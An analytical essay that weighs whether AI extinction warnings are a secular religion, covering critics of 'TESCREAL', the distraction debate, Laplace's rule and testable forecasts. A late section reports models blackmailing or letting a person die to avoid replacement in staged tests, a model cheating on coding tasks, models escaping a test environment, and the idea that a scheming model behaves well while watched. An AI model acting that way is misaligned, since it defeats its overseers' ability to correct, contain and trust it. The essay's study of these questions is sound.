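In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the word refers to something real. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice their shared assumptions, such as support for elections and the right to criticise rulers. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should settle the stars. Outsiders may need someone to point this out. But Brennan thinks Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. A person can accept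 the argument that AI is dangerous without wanting to leave their body or colonise space.

Brennan's later remark that Andreessen expects something like another internet undermines part of this argument, because the essay says both men believe the future will soon become very strange. If the remark is right, they don't share one of the main premises that was supposed to unite them.

Torres's argument also depends on the claim that doomers fear extinction mainly because it would cancel the utopia. There is some evidence for this. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough survivors to rebuild the population would leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, which would make even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction worth more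 than any help to people alive today.

But the fear does not need those numbers. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 5 per cent, then the average number of deaths to expect among the 8.3 billion people alive today is about 415 million. Anyone who believed that would have reason to act, whether or not they cared about galaxies. Brennan makes a related point, that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and do not think the danger is one in a billion. If AI might cause extinction within thirty years, one worries about AI, and if not, one worries more about climate change. Brennan concludes that the disagreement with Torres is really about facts. (The essay later says that it is entirely about what utopia ought to look like. The earlier diagnosis is more convincing.)

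Torres, one of the best-known people to call AI doom a secular religion, also thinks AGI is dangerous. They told Religion News Service that any attempt to realise the TESCREAL utopia will end in human extinction, and that even in the best outcome of the race, machines will sideline and eliminate our species. Torres has called for a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On whether AI development should continue, they are therefore closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen, although Yudkowsky eventually wants an aligned superintelligence and Torres would rather nobody built one.

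*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, uses the critics' genealogical argument against them. It traces their complaints about millenarianism to theological polemics of the early and mid-twentieth century, when Löwith and Voegelin were writing. This lineage is plausible, but Torres could fairly reply that an old argument may still be sound, and effective altruists could defend their own arguments in the same way.

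The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), an essay for scholars of religion, proposes a more modest use of the comparison. It calls the phrase "secular religion" "not a gotcha but a guidepost". It suggests that when AI salesmen write about humanity's destiny, they try to exploit the same pull that moved Torres. Used this way, the phrase gives scholars a reason to look for that pull, which they may find in a company's manifesto but not in a paper on how models acquire goals.

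### Becker's fantasy and Epstein's religion

The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that visions of AI salvation and AI doom depend on the same oversimplified fantasy. In it, intelligence is a single quantity, machines can have almost unlimited amounts of it, and enough of it solves every problem. In Programmable Mutter's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, the political scientist Henry Farrell praises the book for describing how AI functions as a myth. He likens AI's leading thinkers to the alchemists who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to waste his realm's money on a search for the philosopher's stone.

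The comparison with alchemy suits the promise of immortality better than the warning of catastrophe, because alchemists wanted the philosopher's stone and did not try to ban it. Becker's argument about how intelligence and technology work does not depend on religion. It could count against both the hope and the fear, but it counts more strongly against the hope. Paradise would require machines to cure ageing, abolish scarcity and make interstellar travel practical. A catastrophe would require much less, since it is easier to do great damage than to solve those problems. Someone could agree with Becker that intelligence is many different skills with limits and still worry about a system that was very good at hacking, persuasion and biology.

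Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, makes the broadest claim. His book *Tech Agnostic* treats all of technology as the world's most powerful religion, one that needs a reformation. He told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL beliefs in particular are "incredibly religious" and have more influence than most of the world's religions. He compares the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists to skirmishes between denominations that both want to convert everyone else.

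Epstein is a chaplain, so "religion" is hardly an insult here. Epstein is mostly describing devotion and influence, which Arendt would have called a point about religion's role rather than its content. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community religious, Brennan says, then "I'm all for religion". Brennan also admits some family resemblance, remarking that what Lutherans hate most is a different kind of Lutheran.

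### Who benefits from the story

Philip Ball, a British science writer, argues in an October 2026 essay for *Prospect* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He says little about eugenics or lost faith. People had grown up with stories about intelligent machines, and politicians and journalists have few resources for questioning technologists. Companies exploited this, he says, by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and the men came to believe it themselves. The companies also present technical advance as a law of nature, so that nobody thinks to ask whether to build the technology at all. He therefore thinks critics should challenge the framing rather than argue about probabilities.

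Ball is right that interviewers tend to defer. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10 per cent was not unreasonable, the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god" instead of asking how he had arrived at the number. But Ball's own examples fit poorly with his claim that the industry imposed the story. He says that the warnings are years old, and mentions the philosopher Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom worked for an AI company. Hinton did work for one, but he left so that he could speak freely.

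In September, Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that people who work in AI have mostly been wrong in their predictions, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Their record is a fair reason for caution, but their errors have gone in both directions. Between 2022 and 2023, the median AI researcher's forecast for when machines could outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

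Others describe the warnings as advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the Marxist writer Richard Seymour argues that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), published in a business magazine, makes the weaker claim that the warnings can double as a pitch, which they could do even if they were true.

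Wallens goes furthest in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It* (2026), arguing that warnings of extinction conceal the reactionary aims of the people who issue them. She relies on Gebru and Torres for the claim that TESCREAL carries a white supremacist and patriarchal worldview. She asks why the companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is imminent, how the machines would kill everyone, and what the first signs of trouble were. She writes that the experts cannot answer such basic questions.

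They have offered answers to all three, whether or not the answers are good. The signs they cite include the models that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. They usually explain that companies carry on because each expects a rival to build superintelligence if it doesn't. Wallens also allows that individual whistleblowers may have other motives. To show that the warnings hide a political programme, she would need evidence that the people giving them hold its aims and use the warnings to advance them, and a shared intellectual ancestry with eugenicists doesn't show that.

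David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the claim that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false". According to openparliament.ca, he pointed out that the concerns go back decades, to long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thinks they are mainly desperate for something to stop a race that frightens them.

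The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want is also hard to explain as marketing, because a company that hoped to sell superintelligence would gain nothing from it. Soares told The Spectator that states should be prepared to enforce the ban even against a country with nuclear weapons. An executive who warns of extinction while asking for light regulation is much more open to the charge of marketing.

Krueger's point about dates shows that the companies did not invent the warnings, but they can still use them. Gebru and Torres call this "co-opting safety": a firm presents itself as humanity's protector while it releases unsafe products and gathers power. They have a good historical case. Yudkowsky's writing helped inspire OpenAI. Some OpenAI researchers then left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI too careless, and part of their funding came from people connected to effective altruism.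 Twice, people who were worried about AI started a company that sped up the race. That is a serious criticism of how they responded, whether or not they were right about the danger.

Whether talk of doom attracts investors is less clear. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that it does. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed everyone else. They add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. The comparison is a little unfair to the critics, because a deadlier cigarette is no better as a cigarette, whereas an AI that could defeat humanity could presumably also do a company's accounts. (One of the researchers works for the Future of Life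 Institute, which campaigns about AI risk.)

The left is divided on this. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation* on the same day as Ball's September article, Futrelle (2026) wrote that recent reports of AI's destructive power should make people afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively. A socialist who distrusts AI companies has a reason to agree with him, since a corporation that might be building something lethal seems to need more public control than one that only exaggerates what its chatbot can do.

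### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The distraction argument became prominent in June 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI already poses risks. These risks include biased decisions about jobs and loans, false information, invasions of privacy and faked pornography. The editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks".

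*Big bang, low bar*, a reply from 2024, objected that the editors had forgotten a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Using the word "actual" also assumes the answer to the question in dispute. Time spent on superintelligence would be a distraction if it could not kill anyone, but few people would call it a distraction from biased loan decisions if it had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Judging how much attention is too much therefore requires some estimate of the danger, which the distraction argument does not supply.

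Part of the charge can still be tested, namely whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

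In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

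The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They raised the rating of AI's capability of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
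| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted their P values because testing many hypotheses makes it likely that a few will look significant by chance. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the only clear effect is the increase in the top row, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce.

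Hoes and Gilardi found one drop of the kind the distraction argument predicts, in how much impact people in the second experiment expected from immediate harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A large, general distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but the paper's title is stronger than the data justify. In the results section, Hoes and Gilardi say more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of such an effect.

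When asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, participants rated existential risks about the same as immediate ones. Human extinction would presumably matter more than misinformation, so this result suggests that some participants did not take the questions quite literally. They rated immediate harms as considerably more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, whereas critics are mainly worried about the effects of years of coverage and about institutions. A person can care about two problems equally, but a regulator with forty staff has to choose what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulation.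 It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

The evidence about institutions is mixed and mostly anecdotal. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. They also cite an analysis that found steady or growing interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. But they accept that there may be trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do a lot to reduce discrimination but nothing to stop a system that seeks power.

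Steady funding does not settle the matter either, because it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. The weeks after Coxon's resignation offer a better test, since attention to extinction rose suddenly and for reasons unrelated to any change in present harms. Researchers could count the hearings, grants and enforcement actions on discrimination, fraud and working conditions before and after the resignation, and compare places where the story dominated the news with places where it did not. If the counts fell where the story dominated, the critics would have the evidence they now lack.

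## Whether resemblance to religion is evidence against a warning

Many people who compare AI warnings with religion never explain why the comparison should make anyone less worried. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, does explain it. The essay, which the Social Science Research Council published, describes six stages that occur in most millenarian stories and finds all six in talk about AI:

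| Stage | In religious stories | In stories about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is corrupt and disappointing | Bodies are imperfect and human intelligence is declining |
| Prophecy | Someone warns of a cataclysm and tells people to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine and disaster leave only the worthy | People lose their jobs and society is in upheaval |
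| Existential risk | Good and evil fight while humanity's survival is at stake | A superintelligence may not share human values |
| Intervention | A divine figure saves humanity | A researcher solves the alignment problem |
| Utopia | A kingdom of peace and justice begins | People enjoy abundance, settle other planets and live as software |

Thelot concludes that the AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones. On this view, the similarities make the warnings less relevant to policy and chiefly interesting as a sign of very old fears that people have repressed. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

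1. AI warnings have the same form as religious predictions of the end.
2. Religious form is a mark of error, because predictions that have it express old anxieties and not evidence about the future.
3. So AI warnings probably express old anxieties too.
4. Policymakers should give little weight to a warning that expresses an old anxiety.
5. So policymakers should give little weight to AI warnings.

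### A form that fits too easily

The six stages fit AI partly because Thelot combines the views of different people. Moravec and Kurzweil promise escape from the body, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe the danger. Someone who only fears extinction accepts the fourth stage and perhaps the third, and hopes for the fifth. The prophecy also changes from a warning in religion to a promise in the AI story.

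The fifth stage is very broad, covering secular rescues as well as divine ones. Thelot's own example is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. On that definition, an astronomer who reports a dangerous asteroid and asks for money to deflect it has told much of a millenarian story, even though the asteroid might in fact hit.

### What believers make of the comparison

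The argument that a warning is wrong because it resembles religion only appeals to people who already think religious predictions are mistaken. A Christian who expects Christ to return can't object to a forecast merely because it resembles Revelation. *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published in the religious magazine First Things, draws the same parallel but concludes that transhumanists who laugh at the Rapture are open to ridicule themselves, because they too hope for immortal bodies.

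One can criticise belief in the Singularity without assuming that resemblance to religion counts against it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord argued in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011) that neither reasoning nor observation supported the belief, and that people who held it were therefore fideists, who believe on faith alone. They added that religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz also considered fideism irrational. The fault they described is a lack of evidence, which religious believers and atheists can both recognise and more evidence could fix. They were writing about the Singularity in 2011, so their charge can't be applied to today's warnings of extinction without considering what has happened since.

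Even an atheist needs to ask why religious predictions failed before counting their failure as evidence against warnings about AI. William Miller, an American farmer and lay preacher, worked out from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844. He was wrong because Daniel is not a timetable of modern history. Forecasts about AI don't rely on Daniel, so they can't fail for that reason. The forecasters might share some of Miller's other weaknesses, such as a wish to live at the decisive moment of history, but a critic would have to show this separately.

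### How much a shared feature can change

A more careful critic could claim only that warnings with a religious form are wrong more often than others, which may well be true. How much this should lower confidence in a particular warning depends on how often *true* warnings have the same form. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 warnings of disaster are true, so that a warning about which we know nothing else has a 10 per cent chance of being true. To find out what a feature tells us, we take all the warnings that have it and ask what share of them are true:

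probability that the warning is true = true warnings with the feature ÷ all warnings with the feature

Nearly every warning includes the claim that many people are in danger and must change course. If this claim appears in 90 per cent of 100 true warnings and 95 per cent of 900 false ones, then 90 true warnings and 855 false ones include it. The probability that a warning with this claim is true is therefore 90 ÷ 945, or about 9.5 per cent, which is barely lower than the 10 per cent for all the warnings.

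Suppose an optional feature, such as a promise of paradise for those who listen, appears in 20 per cent of the true warnings and 60 per cent of the false ones. Then 20 true warnings and 540 false ones have the feature, and the probability that a warning with it is true drops to 20 ÷ 560, or about 3.6 per cent. This is a substantial reason to doubt such a warning, but it falls well short of a refutation.

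If an optional feature counts against a warning, its absence must count in the warning's favour. In the same example, 80 true warnings and 360 false ones promise no paradise, so a warning without the promise has an 18 per cent chance of being true. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* promises no reward to a chosen few. A critic who thinks such promises are a bad sign should therefore count their absence slightly in the book's favour.

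A critic might also count the same reason for doubt several times, by lowering the probability that a warning is true once for a promised paradise, again for an elect and again for a final reckoning. People who promise a paradise are more likely to also mention an elect and a reckoning, so once we know about the paradise, the other two add much less evidence.

Nobody has counted how often these features appear in a fair sample of true and false warnings, so their real frequencies are unknown. Most of Thelot's parallels look like features that nearly all warnings share, since people who warn of something usually think that the present course is bad, that worse is coming and that somebody could help. Rarer features, such as a guaranteed paradise or a source that nobody can check, are the best candidates for useful evidence, and many AI warnings lack them.

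### When the origin of a belief matters

The argument still needs a reason why a warning's origin should affect how much weight it deserves. Judging the warning by its origin without such a reason is the genetic fallacy. The German chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves in the laboratory.

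A belief's origins matter when they show that someone would hold it whether or not it was true. A doctor who gives every patient the same warning is unreliable in this way, as is a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. Philosophers call an argument for ignoring such a source a debunking argument. It removes a reason for holding a belief but does not show that the belief is false, since the room with the stuck thermometer may really be at 20 degrees.

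In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud argued that people hold religious beliefs because they wish them to be true, but he also wrote that an illusion of this kind need not be false. His example was a middle-class girl who imagines that a prince will come and marry her, which has occasionally happened.

To debunk AI warnings, then, Thelot would need evidence that the people who give them would be just as afraid if the machines were harmless. The steady demand for stories of technological doom, which Landau-Taylor describes in Palladium, is some evidence that this is true of the general public.

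The people who developed the argument are harder to debunk. Yudkowsky originally wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence and changed his mind after studying the problem. A simple longing for a machine saviour would have given him a reason to keep his first opinion. But a longing to live in dramatic times could explain both opinions, so a biography rarely settles the matter. Even if we could fully explain Yudkowsky's psychology, someone with a different psychology could still find his argument convincing.

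The same test applies to people who are not worried. An investor who would call AI safe whatever the evidence is another stuck thermometer.

### Two hundred failed dates

Thelot's favourite Wikipedia list records more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. Their failure can be seen as a reason to doubt the next such prediction, even without a theory about the anxieties behind it.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century, and used it to calculate how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it will happen in the next trial is:

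(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the trials are of the same kind and that every success rate was equally likely before the first trial. After 200 predictions and no successes, it gives a probability of 1 ÷ 202, or about 0.5 per cent, that the next prediction will succeed.

That would be a good reason to ignore AI warnings if they were simply the next trial in the series. But the answer depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases with which we group the new one:

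| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Laplace's rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dates for the end of the world | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| The same dates, if they amount to 20 separate attempts | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Popular technological apocalypses before AI | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| Other human species that disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread | 3 | 3 | 80% |

The second row is included because the 200 dates were not independent. Many came from the same few passages in Daniel and Revelation, and some of Miller's followers calculated new dates after his failed. The third row counts the main fears that Palladium describes: modern weapons between the wars, nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Several of these have not clearly proved wrong, as the environmental cases showed. The 11 per cent also comes more from Laplace's starting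 assumption than from history, because his rule gives 50 per cent when there are no cases at all.

The last row groups humanity with the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the small people of Flores in Indonesia. Archaeologists disagree about how far our ancestors caused their disappearance, and I. J. Good's machine would differ from a Stone Age hunter in almost every way. Still, comparing an AI forecast with the fate of the Neanderthals is no less reasonable than comparing it with a calculation from the Book of Daniel, though each comparison captures only a small part of the forecast.

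A better way to choose a class is by what the forecaster is relying on. Predictions from scripture would then be grouped together, and AI warnings would be grouped with other long arguments about technologies that nobody has built yet. Knowing how often such arguments have been right would be very useful, but no one seems to have counted them properly.

### Nobody is left to count

Like Landau-Taylor's list of technological apocalypses, a record of extinction forecasts can never include one that came true, so counting the failures can be badly misleading.

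On each of a thousand hypothetical planets, scientists issue ten warnings of extinction over the centuries, and each warning has a 50 per cent chance of being right. By the end, about one planet still has inhabitants. Its historians see that all ten warnings were false alarms. Using Laplace's rule, they estimate that the next warning has a 1 in 12 chance of being right, although the real chance is still 1 in 2.

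Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence of our survival. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, humanity's long survival may be some evidence that past dangers were low, even though we could not have observed our own extinction.

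Either way, the problem does little to rescue the religious predictions. Most of them foretold things that people would have noticed, such as the arrival of a messiah or the resurrection of the dead. Disasters short of extinction also leave survivors to record them, so a fair history of alarms should include the plagues, wars and conquests that somebody saw coming. The problem does apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that everyone will die.

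### The AI messiah

Effective altruists debated this question on their own forum. In *The AI messiah*, the political scientist Ryan Briggs (2022) imagined a man who announces that God is coming, perhaps in twenty years, perhaps in two hundred. The man says that if people prepare, they will have heaven on earth and their descendants may fill the galaxy, but that otherwise they will die, or worse. Briggs thought that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment had this form, and he gave them almost no weight because every earlier claim of the kind had been wrong. Surveys of experts inside the community did not persuade him, because deferring to such experts would have misled people before.

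One reader replied with other unlikely announcements. In 1942 a physicist says atomic weapons are coming. In January 2020 a doctor says a new disease could kill millions unless officials lock down a province. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztecs that strangers have landed from enormous boats, and some priests, who have often been wrong, wonder whether a god has returned. (Many historians think the story about the god was invented after the conquest.) These examples show that someone can be right about a huge and sudden change, but the reader picked them knowing how they turned out, just as a compiler of failed prophecies does. They are more useful for showing that the scout deserved a hearing because he had seen the boats, however often the priests had been wrong.

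Briggs answered that he meant a narrower class of claims, in which a godlike being is coming soon and people's conduct beforehand decides between paradise and death. The same reader then asked how many independent claims of that kind there had been. Christianity supplies most of the famous ones and may have influenced many of the rest, so the record could contain far fewer independent failures than it seems to.

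This suggests another explanation for the resemblance. AI might be a real danger that people raised among Christian stories have fitted into a Christian plot, with one superintelligence, one decisive moment and one choice between heaven and hell. If so, the religious form would be a reason to distrust the plot and pay more attention to less dramatic versions, in which many systems gradually take over the economy, but it would not be a reason to think AI is safe. Briggs later wrote something similar in reply to a reader with a Chinese upbringing who had found the comparison puzzling. He still thought the messianic claims were very likely wrong, but he didn't think anyone should become complacent about AI.

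Another reply used the example of a god who answered prayers. Anyone could learn the rituals, companies had made billions from industrial prayer, and the prayers worked better every year. In such a world it would be foolish to ignore news that the god was approaching. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who gives AI warnings the same weight as a stranger's prophecy, because people can see AI improving, but it doesn't show that AI will become dangerous.

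In a longer essay on the same forum, a student of philosophy and religious studies compared AI researchers with evangelical Christians and climate scientists. The student asked whether each group used a reliable method and whether its past predictions had come true, and concluded that climate scientists passed both tests, that evangelicals failed both, and that AI researchers also failed because they had a long history of promising too much. A British report of 1973 found that most workers in the field were disappointed with the results of the previous 25 years, and Japan put $850 million into a computer project that ended quietly in 1992.

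Those are the right questions, and their usefulness doesn't depend on any resemblance to religion. But the failed predictions about AI are weaker evidence against the warning than they look, because most were promises that machines would soon be clever. Such failures count against a warning only while machines are not clever, and they don't show whether a very capable machine would be safe. One commenter pointed out that progress on several AI tests had recently been faster than forecasters expected.

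The student also separated the groups by whether they expect sudden change. Climate change is gradual, while evangelicals and AI researchers both expect a sudden break in history. By this standard, an asteroid strike is a religious idea, but gradual accounts of AI catastrophe are not. The student seems to have accepted that the gradual accounts are not religious, because the essay ends with a serious warning about profit-seeking algorithms slowly taking over economic decisions.

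People who expect the Singularity have usually answered the comparison with religion by listing differences. The blogger Steven Kaas called an essay on the subject *Rapture of the Nerds, Not*. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) quotes a typical list from Wikipedia. According to the list, the Singularity, unlike the Rapture, would have human causes and an uncertain outcome that depends on what people do, it would bring no revenge on unbelievers and no privileges for insiders, and belief in it rests on evidence.

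Human causes and an uncertain outcome are real differences, and they matter because they mean people can do something about the risk. The absence of privileges is more doubtful, since Hughes finds that most people in this subculture expect to be among the lucky ones who merge with the machines. The whole argument is about the evidence, and listing it as a difference doesn't supply any.

### Worldviews and tests

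Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist trained in philosophy, read Yudkowsky and Soares's book alongside work by people who regard AI as a normal technology like electricity. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, she compares the experience to seeing the drawing that looks like a rabbit, then a duck. She found each side compelling while reading it but could not hold both views in mind at once. She concluded that each was a worldview, in which assumptions, evidence, ways of making predictions and values fit together into one story, making a faulty part hard to notice from outside.

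As an example of a value that a reader might miss, Samuel notes that Yudkowsky still thinks humanity should eventually build a superintelligence, because he sees no other way for our species to colonise the galaxies. Someone with no interest in galaxies might weigh the risks differently. But Samuel applies the word "worldview" to both sides, so it gives no reason to prefer the calmer one. Her title is also harsher than her article, in which she finds many of the doomers' arguments "alarmingly compelling". A reader choosing between two complete and incompatible worldviews should look for a fact that one predicts and the other does not.

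Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such facts. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and they begin by noting that critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's book closer to theology than to science because, in their view, it builds long chains of abstract reasoning about ideal, all-powerful beings, explains them with parables, and makes no predictions about the systems that exist today. They say they mean more than that the book sounds religious or is wrong, since a flat-earther is also wrong but at least tries to explain observations.

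This is a much better objection than a list of parallels with Revelation, because it identifies a fault that would be a fault in any subject. It also repeats, with more care, Andreessen's demand for a test. The best reply is to produce predictions that people made before the relevant systems existed, and see how they turned out:

| Prediction | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with goals will try to avoid being shut down or replaced | In scenarios that Anthropic invented in 2025, several models resorted to blackmail or let a person die | Partly borne out |
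| Systems will do what scores well instead of what developers want | Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks | Borne out |
| Capable systems will get out of the places where people confine them | Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in 2026 | Partly borne out |
| One system will leap very quickly from weakness to overwhelming power | Several companies' models have improved step by step over years | Not borne out so far |

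The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the prediction about shutdown in 2008. In the best-known of Anthropic's scenarios, a model working as an email assistant learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several companies often threatened to expose him. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the result shows that models can do this under pressure, but not how often they do it in ordinary use. The escape, which Fortune (2026) also reports, does not reveal a lasting wish to be free.

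Yudkowsky defended the prediction of a sudden leap in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He has done better on some other questions. When he and Paul Christiano compared forecasts on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more and Christiano put it at 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, so it is only a small point in Yudkowsky's favour, and it concerns AI's abilities rather than its goals.

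Yudkowsky and Soares say that the blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitic outbursts seen in AI systems are what one would expect from machines with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the drives look human. They have a point about the word "alien". But a superintelligence with the drives of a human blackmailer would not be reassuring, so whether developers can reliably remove such behaviour matters more than whether the drives are alien or human.

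The record on that question is mixed. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, models became far better at doing what users ask because developers released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that it would be so easy to make such capable systems friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the models to seem friendly, so their friendliness is little evidence of the models' goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office, because poisoners also share food.

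The comparison is funny but not quite fair. We know a great deal about why colleagues bring biscuits, and nobody selected this colleague from millions of candidates for appearing generous. But the complaint behind it is sound. If blackmail in a test makes someone more afraid of AI, a model that passes the test must make them at least slightly less afraid, or they are no longer learning from the tests.

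The main disagreement is about whether people will still be able to correct AI systems. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems are like Microsoft today, too strong to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, so people can find and fix faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a period won't help, because a system that is planning to resist has good reason to behave well until it can win. They illustrate this with dragons that grow up slowly and then act together to burn their owners.

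The dragons prove nothing, as Barnett and colleagues say, but researchers can test the claim behind them. If it is right, models should behave better when their input suggests that someone is watching, and the gap between watched and unwatched behavior should matter more as models become more capable. If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal workings, and kept finding none that would produce such a gap in stronger and stronger systems, that would be strong evidence against the claim. No test will directly settle what a superintelligence would do, but the claim is very different from theology because evidence can count against it.

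A warning that gives dates can also be publicly proved wrong. In an essay in Palladium, Landau-Taylor complains that careful prophets of technological doom speak only of scenarios and possibilities, so they can never be refuted, and notes that Yudkowsky makes a point of giving no dates. Kokotajlo's group did give dates. When they published *AI 2027*, their median estimates for the arrival of human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2032.

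### Hughes's four biases

James Hughes has found a better use for the parallel with religion than deciding whom to believe. Hughes, in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, treats millennial movements as a record of the mistakes people tend to make when they think about the end of the world. He picks out four:

- They become too hopeful and underestimate the danger.
- They become too gloomy and overestimate it.
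- They decide that nothing anyone does will make a difference.
- They decide that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving everybody.

Hughes's example of misplaced alarm is bioterrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government concentrated on biological attacks, which he considered less likely and less deadly than a natural pandemic. In 2008, twelve years before the Covid-19 pandemic, he suggested that people might not be anxious enough about new diseases to make governments prepare. Apocalyptic feeling had been a poor guide, with too much concern about bioterrorism and too little about natural pandemics.

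UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* also offers some evidence about fatalism, from a survey of 1,409 Americans, about a third of whom expected the world to end in their lifetime. Respondents who thought God controlled the end were less likely to support measures against global dangers, while those who thought the end was near and humans were causing it supported more extreme measures than other people did. These are only correlations, but they suggest that most people who warn about AI should worry less about becoming passive than about supporting drastic measures too readily.

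Hughes's list doesn't require anyone to think religion is false. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon, restates it in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008) for other Mormons, who believe in a literal millennium. He tells them to treat the grimmer prophecies as warnings that people can act on, and to remember that the work of salvation belongs to everyone.

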